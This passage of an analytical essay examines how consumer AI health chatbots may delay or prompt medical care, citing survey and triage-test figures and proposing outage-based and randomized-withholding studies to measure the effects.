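An error rate usually measures what people decide, but not how long they take or how they feel in the meantime. Someone who follows a chatbot's home remedies for four days before seeing a doctor eventually makes the right decision, but the delay may have made the illness worse. The first KFF poll found that 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health later consulted a doctor, but it doesn't show whether they went sooner or later than they would have without AI.

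Chatbots may lead some people to delay care and others to seek it. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% of participants said they had postponed a doctor's visit because AI reassured them, and 25.3% said they had sought care because AI recommended it. Either group may include people who made the right choice. The difference between the two percentages doesn't measure net harm, because an unnecessary appointment is much less harmful than a heart attack mistaken for indigestion.

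The balance of harms also depends on how common emergencies and non-urgent cases are. The test of ChatGPT Health in early 2026 found that it rated 52% of emergencies as too mild and 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent. The test used 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). Suppose that 1,000 users include 20 with an emergency and 500 who could safely stay at home. At those rates, the tool would understate about 10 emergencies and send 325 people to a doctor needlessly. Even if each needless visit did only a little harm, together they could account for a large part of the total.

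Alarm is a harm in itself, but search engines can alarm people too. Mendel and colleagues found that people reported fewer negative feelings after asking a language model than after using a search engine. That is a benefit if their symptoms were harmless, but feeling calmer may have made people who needed a doctor less likely to see one.

Evidence about what patients actually do is scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that experiments on self-diagnosis and triage mostly measured what people intended to do. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, writes that researchers know "next to nothing" about patients who use these tools on their own. No studies seem to have used chatbot outages, national bans or patients' health records to fill this gap yet. Shi and colleagues' study of a change in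 access has a similar design, but it measured web searches, not health.

An outage study could compare visits to emergency departments while a popular chatbot was down with visits at the same times in other weeks. The effect would probably be small. Suppose that 5% of people who would otherwise go to an emergency department ask a chatbot first, and that a tenth of them stay at home because of its advice. An outage would then raise visits by about 0.5%, or less if people switched to another chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need records of more than 300,000 visits made during outages, even if they knew exactly how many visits to expect. They would then have to check the patients' diagnoses to see how many of the extra visits were necessary.

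Randomly withholding access would require far fewer people. Researchers could recruit regular chatbot users, block chatbots for half of them for a few months, and ask everyone to record each health question and what they did about it. The blocked group's records would give the substitution mix directly, including the questions on which people did nothing. With participants' consent, researchers could also use health records to check whether one group saw doctors later or had more emergencies than the other. They would have to let people leave the blocked group at any time, but keep those who left in the analysis.
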